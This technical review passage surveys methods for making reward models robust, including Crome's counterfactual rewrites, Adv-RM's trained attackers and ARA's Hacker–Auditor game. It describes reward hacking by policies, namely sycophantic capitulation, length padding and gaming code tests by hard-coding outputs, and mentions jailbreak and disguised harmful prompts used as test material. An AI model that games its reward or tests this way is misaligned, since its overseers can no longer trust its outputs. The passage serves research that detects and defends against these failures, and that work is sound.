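There is little evidence on how this training affects cues it doesn't target. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model on its own cue and on RewardBench, where average scores hardly changed. They also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. The share of pairs in which the reward models chose the longer version fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the share fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%. Disagreement with people fell by about as much as when each cue had its own training run, while the RewardBench score dropped by around 0.9%. One set of pairs can evidently reduce reliance on several cues at once, but the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained against jargon comes to rely more on, say, a confident tone.

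Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark score computed on a fixed set of responses, however large, can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the policy to another shortcut, even if the true reward of every response is known. The difference appears only in the responses that a policy produces once it trains on the corrected reward. They recommend optimising at least two policies, by best-of-N or by training, and reporting how length, confidence and sycophancy drift along with correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

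## Editing answers along the attributes that matter

In Crome (causally robust reward modeling), a language model lists the few attributes that should decide how good an answer to a given question is, then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them at a time. The reward model trains on these rewrites, and nobody has to list the spurious features. Other methods that train on rewrites require someone to name the spurious feature or produce a paraphrase that changes nothing important. Srivastava and colleagues proposed Crome in June 2025 and published a revised version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They argue that a question has only a handful of causal attributes, while the spurious ones are numerous and mostly unknown.

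### One question through the procedure

The team's worked example starts with a request for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Both answers in the preference pair name greenhouse gas emissions and changes in land use. The chosen answer also explains how each one causes warming and mentions that there are other causes. The rejected answer leaves out most of the explanation and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

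Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, reads the question and both answers and lists five attributes with a weight for each: accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). It also lists five specific things that raise or lower each attribute. For clarity, one of these is a reference to a source the reader can't see. The training loss doesn't use the weights, so a pair about conciseness counts as much as a pair about accuracy.

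Next, Gemini writes a worse version of the chosen answer and a better version of the rejected answer for each attribute, under instructions to leave everything else alone:

| Attribute | Chosen answer made worse | Rejected answer made better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claims that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" | Explains the greenhouse effect and how dark surfaces absorb heat |
| Completeness | Leaves the description cells empty | Says that the gases trap heat and that other causes exist |
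| Clarity | Drops the explanation of how each cause leads to warming | Says that the gases trap heat and adds an example about deforestation |
| Format | Runs the table together as plain text | Adds an introductory sentence |
| Conciseness | Adds padding and repetition | Drops the table's header row |

Each rewrite forms a training pair with the answer it came from. A language model then checks whether the rewrite substantially changed the intended attribute and nothing else. Of the ten rewrites, only the more concise version of the rejected answer failed.

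These pairs teach the reward model what should change the score. Crome also adds ties under an unrelated question, as RRM does, to teach it what to ignore. For instance, the chosen answer and the version with empty cells might appear as a tie under a question about computer cables. RRM's ties use only original answers, but Crome's also include the rewrites. An edit for completeness often changes the length too, and the tie should stop the reward model from learning to reward length.

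The last step is RRM's filter, which drops the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right. The original dataset, UltraFeedback, has about 60,000 pairs. The procedure creates roughly 20 new pairs for each original pair, and about 2.5 of those remain after the checks and the filter.

This filter tends to keep labelling mistakes. If Gemini is told to make an answer worse but improves it instead, a good baseline will score the new answer higher than the original, contradicting the label, so the pair will pass. Srivastava and colleagues don't report an error rate for the labels, but suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of the new pairs are mislabelled and all of these pass. Since only one new pair in eight passes, the mislabelled pairs would make up 16% of the new pairs used in training.

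### The combined loss

The loss adds a term for ties to the usual Bradley–Terry term:

L = −Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(r(A₁) − r(A₂)) + log σ(r(A₂) − r(A₁))]

The first sum covers the original pairs and the pairs with upgraded or degraded answers. The second covers the tied pairs, where A₁ and A₂ are the two answers. The team set λ, the weight of the ties, to 1. A tied pair contributes 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they are two points apart, so training brings the scores closer together.

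Both the June 2025 version and the ICLR version print the second term with the opposite sign. With that sign, the reward model could lower its loss without limit by pushing the scores of tied answers further apart. This is almost certainly a misprint, since Srivastava and colleagues say the term encourages a difference of about zero.

### A theorem and its premises

The June 2025 version contains a theorem about why editing causal attributes should work. It describes an idealised case with k causal attributes and ℓ spurious ones, each either present or absent. The true reward is a weighted sum of the causal attributes and of products of two of them, and most of the weights are zero. The learner doesn't know which attributes are spurious, so it has to consider weights for all of them. It sees m edited pairs, each of which flips one causal attribute, and picks the smallest weights that fit.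 Up to a constant factor, the error in its weights is at most

R · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m))

R is the total size of the true weights, leaving out a few of the largest. If only those few are nonzero, R is zero and the learner recovers the true reward exactly. The number of spurious features appears only inside a logarithm, so with five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious features to 10,000 would only double the number of pairs needed to keep the second term the same.

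The proof relies on the idea that a feature can't explain the difference between two answers if it is the same in both. If an edit changes accuracy but not length, comparing the original and edited answers doesn't teach the learner to reward length.

The proof therefore assumes that spurious features are not effects of causal ones. This assumption fails whenever making an answer clearer also makes it longer. In the worked example, the better answer is clearly longer in five of the nine pairs that passed the check, about the same length in three, and shorter only in the pair where Gemini added padding. If every clarity edit adds words, the learner can't tell from the clarity pairs whether clarity or length made the answer better, and ordinary preference pairs have the same problem. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the June version, where they give length changing with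 clarity as an example and call such features very hard to separate. They rely on the ties to deal with it, but the theorem doesn't cover the ties. As with RRM, what the model learns from off-topic answers may also fail to carry over to on-topic ones.

Three other assumptions also limit what the theorem can tell us about Crome:

- Each edit has to change a single causal attribute. In the example, the upgrades for clarity and completeness both add the same statement about gases trapping heat.
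- The learner has to see exactly how much better one answer is, whereas a preference label only gives the direction.
- The proof lets R leave out fewer than k/80 weights. With the five attributes that Crome lists for a question, R can't leave out any, and the bound is then larger than the error from setting every weight to zero.

The ICLR version drops the theorem, except for one remaining remark about its error bound, and leaves formal guarantees to future work. It adds a check on length. In the edited pairs, the difference in length between the better and the worse answer clusters more tightly around zero than in the original data, with no shift towards the better answer being longer. This should discourage the reward model from giving a fixed bonus for length, but the model could still use length as a proxy for completeness on questions where longer answers tend to be more complete.

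### Accuracy on fixed pairs

Srivastava and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model, an RRM and a Crome model on UltraFeedback, each in a pairwise and a Bradley–Terry form. The RewardBench accuracies below are percentages for the models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs. The figures are the same in both versions of the paper.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
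|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| Bradley–Terry, Crome | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

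Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety and, in the pairwise form, reasoning. The team also tried two other base models. Crome's average beat RRM's in all six combinations of base model and form, by 1.1 to 5.5 points, but Crome scored lower than RRM on Chat Hard in three of them.

Crome's large gain in safety comes partly from making up for weak training data. When the team started from 20,000 prompts in Skywork, a stronger preference dataset, even the ordinary reward model scored 88.7% on safety, and Crome's lead over RRM shrank to 1.2 points on safety and 1.8 points on average. The rewriting instructions may also have contributed to the gain. The appendix labels its prompt for degrading answers "Non-Safety" and gives none for safety questions, so it isn't clear how Gemini was told to handle those.

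On the harder RewardBench 2, Crome scored 63.6% overall and RRM 62.0%. Crome was more than nine points ahead on both factuality and safety. It trailed RRM on mathematics (61.8% to 66.1%) and following precise instructions (31.9% to 37.5%), and slightly on staying on topic. Its mathematics score was also below the ordinary model's 63.9%, so the gain on RewardBench's reasoning items did not carry over to harder problems.

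To test robustness to rewording, the team rebuilt 23 of the edits in reWordBench. In the pairwise form, Crome beat RRM on 21 of them, with an average lead of 9.1 points across all 23. Three jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, account for more than half of that average, with leads of 28 to 51 points. The average lead on the other 20 edits is about 4 points. Crome's largest deficit was 31 points, on an edit that appends the losing program to the winning one as code that never runs.

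The ICLR version also tests length directly, using RewardBench items whose correct answer is shorter than the wrong one. When the gap was at least 100 tokens, the ordinary model chose correctly in 63.5% of cases, RRM in 67.7% and Crome in 83.2%. Some of Crome's lead may be its gain in safety counted a second time, because the correct answer to a dangerous request is often a one-line refusal and the wrong one a detailed plan. A breakdown by category would settle this, but the paper doesn't give one.

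### Which of the new pairs matter

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome's ties with two alternatives. One labels an answer and its paraphrase as a tie. The other, which they call causally aligned neutrals, rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one on every listed attribute while keeping its own style, then labels the two as a tie. The table shows accuracy relative to RRM, in percentage points:

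| Ties added to the edited pairs | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Safety | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question (Crome) | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrases | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +9.9 |
| Causally aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated question and causally aligned | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +11.3 |

The edited pairs alone produce all of the safety gain and most of the robustness to rewording. Ties under an unrelated question mainly restore accuracy on Chat Hard, which includes wrong answers written for a similar question. On reWordBench, the reward model does about a point worse with these ties than with no ties.

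This doesn't fit the team's explanation very well. The ties are supposed to teach the reward model to ignore spurious features, and reWordBench measures this most directly. Causally aligned ties do help there, perhaps because both answers are on topic, as they are in the test. The team chose the unrelated questions because they scored better on RewardBench and need no further rewriting, which could introduce errors.

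To check whether the choice of attributes matters, the team also replaced Gemini's lists with five fixed attributes that are often spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. RewardBench accuracy was considerably lower than with Gemini's lists, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more rewritten pairs.

### Choosing responses and training policies

The June 2025 version tests optimisation only with best-of-N selection. Gemma-2-9B generated responses to 2,985 RewardBench prompts, and GPT-4 compared the responses that each reward model scored highest. With 32 responses per prompt, Crome's selection beat the ordinary reward model's in 44.79% of comparisons, lost in 21.88% and tied in the rest. The results against RRM were almost the same.

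The win rates don't support the Crome paper's claim that Crome is also robust to rare spurious features, which tend to appear only when N is large. Crome's share of wins rises from 28% at N = 4 to 45% at N = 32, but its share of losses rises by about the same proportion, from 14% to 22%. Excluding ties, Crome wins about two thirds of comparisons at every N. Ties probably become rarer because two reward models are less likely to pick the same response out of 32 than out of four. Best-of-32 is also mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats.

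On grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, Crome chose correct solutions more often than the other two reward models for each N up to 16. The differences were small, with all accuracies between about 85% and 89%.

The safety test gives a less favourable picture. WildGuardTest contains harmful requests, many of them disguised, and harmless ones. The first three columns of figures show how often the chosen response complied with a harmful request:

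| Responses per prompt | Ordinary | RRM | Crome | Crome's refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% | 7.0% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 6.0% |

Crome did best at every N, and its refusal rate on harmless requests was similar to that of the other two. But all three reward models picked harmful responses more often when there were more responses to choose from. Crome only slows this trend, despite its 87% accuracy on RewardBench's safety items.

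The ICLR version goes beyond best-of-N by training policies. In each of three rounds, Gemma-2-9B wrote four responses per prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. The results are for AlpacaEval 2:

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
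| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

Crome had the highest length-controlled win rate, but its policy's answers were only 4% shorter than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, and their raw win rate was a point below RRM's. RRM didn't shorten answers here either, although it had cut their length by 29% in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which used different preference data and a different DPO setup. So the reward model that usually scored the shorter answer higher when it was correct still produced a policy that wrote long answers. This fits Lamparth and colleagues' argument that tests on fixed responses can't show how a policy will behave.

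These experiments partly answer the objection about best-of-N. The policy produced new responses after each round, so its responses could drift away from the reward model's training data. But the ICLR version has no reinforcement learning with PPO or a similar algorithm and no gold reward, so it can't show whether quality eventually falls with further training. The form of the reward model also matters, because PPO usually needs a score for each response, which the pairwise form doesn't give. The Bradley–Terry form does, but there Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench was only 2.0 points.

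### The attribute writer's blind spots

Crome treats a feature as causal if a language model lists it, so a mistaken list can strengthen the reward model's reliance on a spurious feature. The ICLR version compares the lists that Gemini and a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote for the same questions. One question is whether a man is holding his daughter, given only that the baby is dressed in pink, and the correct answer is that we can't tell. Both models listed confidence as an attribute of a good answer. If Gemini upgrades answers by making their tone more confident, they will train the reward model to prefer assertive wording, a bias that Fein and colleagues found reward models already have.

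Over 50 questions, the two models' lists shared an average of 3.5 to 3.7 attributes out of five, so the lists don't depend much on which model writes them. They could still be wrong, because language models can share a bias.

The writer's knowledge of facts is another limit. In the global warming example, the chosen answer states that land reflects less sunlight after people clear a forest. Cleared land usually reflects more, because forests are dark. Gemini didn't list this as an error, and the sentence appears in the winning answer of all five pairs made by degrading the chosen answer.

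The quality of the model that writes the edited answers matters a good deal. When Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini, Crome's RewardBench average fell from 87.84% to 85.15%, which halved its lead over RRM. On reWordBench, the lead fell from 8.4 points to 3.2. Crome still did better than RRM overall, but was 3.3 points behind it on Chat Hard.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether Crome simply copies the preferences of Gemini, which wrote its training rewrites, by asking Gemini directly which of two answers was better. Gemini scored 84.96% on RewardBench, about three points below the Crome model trained on its rewrites, so the rewrites add something beyond Gemini's direct judgements. On safety, though, Gemini scored 86.3% and Crome 87.0%, which suggests that much of Crome's safety gain comes from Gemini.

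RRM had no help from Gemini. The team gave it up to 50% more preference data to match the cost of Crome's rewriting, but this barely changed its accuracy. A closer comparison would have used Gemini to label extra pairs for RRM, so that both methods could benefit from Gemini's knowledge.

In the ICLR version, the team checks the rewrites for two side effects besides length. By GPT-4.1 mini's ratings, improving an answer on its listed attributes didn't make it more sycophantic. For harmful requests, 21.3% of the upgraded answers were refusals, compared with 17.2% of the originally chosen ones. The team takes this as evidence that the edits promote safe behaviour, but the standard deviations were 13.3 and 9.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

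Neither version includes human judgements of the results. UltraFeedback's preferences come from ratings by GPT-4, Gemini wrote the attributes and the edits, and GPT-4 judged the best-of-N choices. The judge's instructions put accurate, relevant and comprehensive content above style and length. These criteria are similar to the attributes that Gemini lists, which may be part of why the judge favours Crome. The instructions make a crude preference for length less likely, but they don't protect against errors that Gemini and GPT-4 have in common, such as treating a confident but false claim as true.

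The attributes can instead come from the people who give the preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, 2026) trains a reward model on preferences that come with a stated reason, and reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when the data change. A stated reason shows what that person cared about, which a language model can only guess from the two answers. Giving a reason takes annotators more work than just choosing an answer, and they may not always know or report what swayed them.

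## Training against responses found by an attacking policy

Crome relies on a language model's predictions about what makes an answer good. Another approach is to search for the reward model's mistakes by training a language model to write poor responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers then add these adversarial responses to the reward model's training data as the rejected responses in new preference pairs. A policy trained with RLHF would carry out a similar search later anyway, but nobody would be correcting the mistakes it found.

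This approach treats a feature as spurious if an attacker can use it to raise the score of a bad response. The hard part is knowing that the response is bad without paying people to read it.

### From a 2016 proposal to Adv-RM

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested searching for cases where a reward model and human judges disagree, and training the reward model on them. They did not build such a system, and their version would have needed people to judge what the search found. Leike, Krueger and colleagues returned to the idea in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018) and warned that it could require a lot of data.

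Later work used parts of this approach. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, but its targets were chatbots rather than reward models. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a verifier against an adversary on school mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

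For open-ended responses, nobody had an easy way to label the attacks. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology labeled them with a second reward model. They described the method, Adv-RM, in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (April 2025).

### How the attacker earns its reward

Call the target's score R1 and the second reward model's score R2, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold T is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The attacker's reward is

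R1 − λR2, if R1 is above T

R1 − 25, otherwise

The team tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 10 and T = 0.4, a response with R1 = 1.5 and R2 = −0.5 gets a reward of 1.5 + 5 = 6.5. A response with R1 = 0.2 falls below the threshold and gets 0.2 − 25 = −24.8, whatever score the second model gives it.

The paper writes the second line as R1 − C, and its appendix sets C to −25. Taken literally, that would give the failed attack a reward of 25.2, and the attacker would do best by failing every time. But the paper explains that the constant is meant to make the second case worse than the first, so 25 must be a penalty.

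The threshold keeps the attacker from being rewarded for text that both reward models score low. Without it, a response that both models score at −3 would earn −3 + 30 = 27. The large λ keeps the attacker from being rewarded for responses that both models score high, but to different degrees. If λ were 1, a response with R1 = 5 and R2 = 2 would earn 3 points, more than the 2 points for a response with R1 = 1.5 and R2 = −0.5. With λ = 10, the first response earns −15. When Bukharin and colleagues removed the threshold, their attack success rate fell from 92.9% to zero. When they weighted the two models equally, it fell to 16.4%.

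The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learns through RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Once a response is past the threshold, lowering R2 by one standard deviation adds as much to the attacker's reward as raising R1 by ten standard deviations. The reward therefore mainly favors responses that get an acceptable score from the target and a very low one from the second model. It gives the attacker much less incentive to reach the target's highest scores, which RLHF trains a policy to reach.

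After the search, the team keeps only responses that pass the threshold and have an R1 − λR2 value more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Without this filter, the success rate was 73.3%.

### Is disagreement a sign of poor quality?

Adv-RM labels every attack as worse than an ordinary response without having anyone judge the two, so it assumes that a response is probably bad when the two reward models disagree about it strongly enough. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption with the gold-reward design. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label the training pairs, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on those pairs in different orders.

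On ordinary responses, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the gold score (−0.05). On the attacker's responses the correlation was −0.70, although the target's scores were similar in the two sets. The team concludes that disagreement is useful for finding extreme failures but would mostly add noise if used as a penalty during policy training. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found that subtracting the variance of an ensemble's scores reduced over-optimisation.

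The paper uses one symbol for both the plain difference between the scores and R1 − λR2, so it isn't clear which of the two these correlations measure. With λ at 10, R1 − λR2 is mostly R2 with its sign reversed. If the correlations use the latter, the −0.70 might show little more than that the second reward model still gives bad responses low scores when the target doesn't. That would be enough to justify the labels in this experiment, but the justification would depend on how good the second model is.

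The experiment is also a favourable case because both reward models were trained on the gold model's labels, so bias in the labels could not make their scores differ from the gold score. With human labels, both models could learn the same bias and agree on a wrong score.

### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. An attack succeeded if the targeted reward model scored the adversarial response in a pair higher but a judge preferred the other response.

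| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Two simpler attacks did much worse with human judges. Swapping words for synonyms succeeded 13% to 20% of the time, and training a policy far past its best point succeeded 18% to 24% of the time.

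The human figures come from four annotators and about 50 pairs per method, with standard errors of 5 to 6 points for the 83% and 79%. Even the perfect score is compatible with a true rate of around 94%. The 24% for the second target, with Llama 405B as judge, is more uncertain. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may mislead language-model judges too, which is plausible here because the judge and that target both belong to the Llama family. The scoring rule may also contribute, since a language-model judge's choice counted only if it picked the same response in both orders. But under the same rule, the figure with DeepSeek-R1 as judge was 71%.

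Each target model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model could reward a long answer with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one could reward text without punctuation.

Attacks rarely worked on a reward model other than the one they were designed for. Some transferred weakly in cases involving the Skywork model, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models. This is partly because the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model served as the second reward model in attacks on the other two targets, so the attacker was trained to find responses which that model scored low. This made transfer to it close to impossible, so the lack of transfer doesn't show that the models have few weaknesses in common.

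These failures also look different from an ordinary policy's over-optimised responses. In the synthetic experiments, the policy trained for three times too long often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The team counted a response as a successful attack only if its gold score was far below the starting model's average. By that test, only 1.3% of the over-trained policy's responses to test prompts were successful attacks, compared with all of Adv-RM's, for which the team picked the best of four attempts per prompt.

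### Retraining on the attacks

Each new training pair has an adversarial response as the loser and a response from the starting model as the winner. To avoid choosing a poor response as the winner, the team picks one that the target reward model scores above average for the prompt but below the adversarial response. The team adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trains a new reward model from scratch on the combined set, and repeats the attack on the new model. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and the team stopped.

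In the synthetic setting, the policy trained with Adv-RM reached a slightly higher peak gold score than the others and lost less of it afterwards. Its answers also lengthened less. With real preference data, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. RRM was a strong baseline in these experiments, and since it only adds other pairs to the training data, developers could combine it with Adv-RM.

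The RewardBench average rose only from 83.29% to 83.99%. The Chat Hard score rose nearly three points and Reasoning more than one, while Chat fell about one. Testing only on fixed responses, as RewardBench does, would have shown very little of the method's benefit.

The policy did best with around 1,000 adversarial pairs, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. Reinforcement learning doesn't reward an attacker for varying its approach once it finds one that works.

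Nobody has shown why training the reward model on gibberish and missing punctuation restrains a policy whose usual faults are padding and formatting. The pairs may teach the reward model to give higher scores to text resembling the starting model's, since that model wrote every preferred response. This would work somewhat like a KL penalty built into the reward, and would fit the pattern of longer training with little gain in peak quality. A useful control would pair the same preferred responses with bad ones that the target reward model already scores low.

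Adv-RM takes about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF takes 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round trains another attacker and another reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672. This count seems to leave out training the second reward model, which would add about 32 GPU-hours if the developer doesn't already have one.

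### Exploits that both reward models share

Suppose both reward models overrate long answers, and a padded response gets 2.0 from the target model and 1.8 from the other. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 2 − 18 = −16. The search therefore trains the attacker to avoid the shortcut that both models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a response if all the reward models wrongly score it highly. In their synthetic experiments, the two models differed only in the order of their training data, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pre-training share many mistakes.

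Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested Adv-RM on three familiar exploits: abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, writing too much, and gaming code tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Policy | Gives in to the user | Mean length (tokens) | Games the code tests |
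|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble mean | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the team's own attacks | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| ARA, the team's full method | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that both reward models learned from the same data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Adv-RM still removed about 60% of the rise in sycophancy and 72% of the rise in length. The ensemble mean removed only slightly less (53% and 61%), which makes sense if both methods depend on disagreement between reward models. The team ran Adv-RM as a baseline for its own method, so the exact gaps deserve some caution.

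### Training an attacker and a detector together

Adversarial reward auditing (ARA) uses a single frozen reward model and trains two other networks against each other. The Hacker is a language model that learns to raise the reward. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability, A, that a response got its score without exploiting the reward model.

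The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus 0.5 × log A, minus a KL penalty, where A is the probability the Auditor gives that the response is genuine. The log term lowers the reward by only 0.05 points when A is 90%, but by 1.15 points when A is 10%. The Hacker therefore has to keep finding exploits that the current Auditor misses. A store of earlier exploits keeps the Auditor from forgetting them.

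The Auditor needs labelled examples of exploits, and many of the Hacker's high-scoring responses might be good. Beigi and colleagues compare each one with a preference pair for the same prompt, using the suspicion score

S = (1 − C) × G

G is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. C measures how closely, in the reward model's activations, the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. If the rejected response scores 0, the preferred one 1 and the Hacker's 3, G is 2. S is then 1.6 if C is 0.2, which means the response got its high score in an unusual way, but only 0.2 if C is 0.9.

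This has a blind spot similar to Adv-RM's. If labellers usually chose the more flattering answer, flattery is part of the direction that C treats as normal, so a flattering exploit will look normal too. The team acknowledges that ARA may not catch failures that follow the preference direction or come from faulty preference data. But removing C only raised sycophancy from 36.4% to 38.1% and code gaming from 18.4% to 21.7%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on that direction.

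An ordinary RLHF run then uses the trained Auditor to reduce the reward for exploits, multiplying each reward by A squared, or by A cubed for code. In one test, the average A was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. At those averages, squaring would leave a genuine response with about 79% of its reward and an exploit with about 4%. The policy scored 78.6 for helpfulness, close to the 79.2 from ordinary training, while Adv-RM's policy scored 72.8.

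Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses, which is the procedure closest to Adv-RM. Retraining reduced all three exploits more than Adv-RM did, but left the policy slightly less helpful. They argue that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor checks every response. But the Auditor is also frozen during RLHF, so its advantage must come from using information in the activations that the score leaves out, or from having been trained against a Hacker that was itself trained to evade it. A policy trained for long enough might still learn to evade the Auditor.

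Exploits and defences both carried over between tasks to some extent. Training a Hacker only to game code tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Auditors trained on sycophancy or on length detected the other exploit fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. AUC is the chance of ranking a random genuine response above a random exploit, so guessing gives 0.5. Transfer to or from code gaming was weaker, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62.

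*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a similar contest to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. A generator is trained to change correct reasoning steps into incorrect ones that the reward model fails to detect. As training goes on, the errors become subtler and the reward model has to detect them. The generator earns its reward only if the altered step is actually wrong, so the label doesn't depend on another reward model's score.

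The policy being trained can also serve as the attacker. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model together on mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 test collapsed around step 120, from 58% to below 52%, while the training reward jumped to almost 1, its maximum. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The experiment shows that joint updates can prevent a collapse, but accuracy also improved steadily with rule-based rewards, so developers could have avoided using a learned reward model on these problems.

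The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes another method, APO, as an alternating game between the language model and the reward model that doesn't need new human labels at every step. The survey warns that such games can settle into a state where the language model still exploits the reward model, but less visibly. Without some outside source of truth, training doesn't push either model out of that state.

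### Searching without training an attacker

Adv-RM has to train a new language model for every round. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), steers an existing one instead. It looks for both good responses that the reward model scores too low and bad ones that it scores too high.

To find an underrated good response, the search builds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes the most likely next tokens from a well-aligned model and picks the one that gives the partial response the lowest reward. To find an overrated bad response, it takes the candidates from a misaligned model, trained on reversed preferences, and picks the one that gives the highest reward. The method labels a response good if the aligned model generated it and bad if the misaligned one did. A further term is meant to keep the text fluent,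 but the formula printed for good responses has the wrong sign and would favour unlikely tokens.

This way of labelling can find a shortcut that every reward model shares, because it doesn't need a second reward model to judge the responses. However, steering an aligned model towards low reward might make its response worse, and then the label would be wrong and the reward model right. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether the responses still fitted their labels, and suggest collecting human preferences for the new responses to improve the data.

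REFORM applies the search to the 5% of training pairs that are easiest for the reward model, on the grounds that these influence it most. In the experiments, REFORM enlarged the training sets by 10%, while RRM's augmentation made them eight times as large. The team edited test responses by adding padding, repeating or capitalising harmful phrases, or misspelling harmful words. On average, REFORM lost less accuracy under these edits than ordinary training or RRM, though it did slightly worse on capitalisation. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Neither drop is distinguishable from chance with 512 test pairs per dataset.

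Attackers can also vary the prompt. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build disguised harmful requests out of a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a forensics expert asks how to make a deepfake for a courtroom demonstration. The same model writes a harmful and a safe response to each request, so each pair comes with a label. When a combination works, *ARES* is more likely to reuse its components in later requests.

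ARES sorts failures by which model went wrong. If only one model fails, developers retrain that model. Failures are most serious when the policy writes something harmful and the reward model scores it highly, because RLHF would then reinforce the behaviour. ARES therefore repairs the reward model before the policy. The experiments used a policy with just 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion.

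*RewardExplainer* searches for exploits in the form of written descriptions, and it produced six descriptions from 50 scored response pairs. They include redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. A person can read the list and reject any item that is actually a merit, as putting numbers on uncertainty sometimes is. Adv-RM doesn't allow this check because it outputs a thousand strange responses without explaining what they have in common.

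### When the same attack stops working

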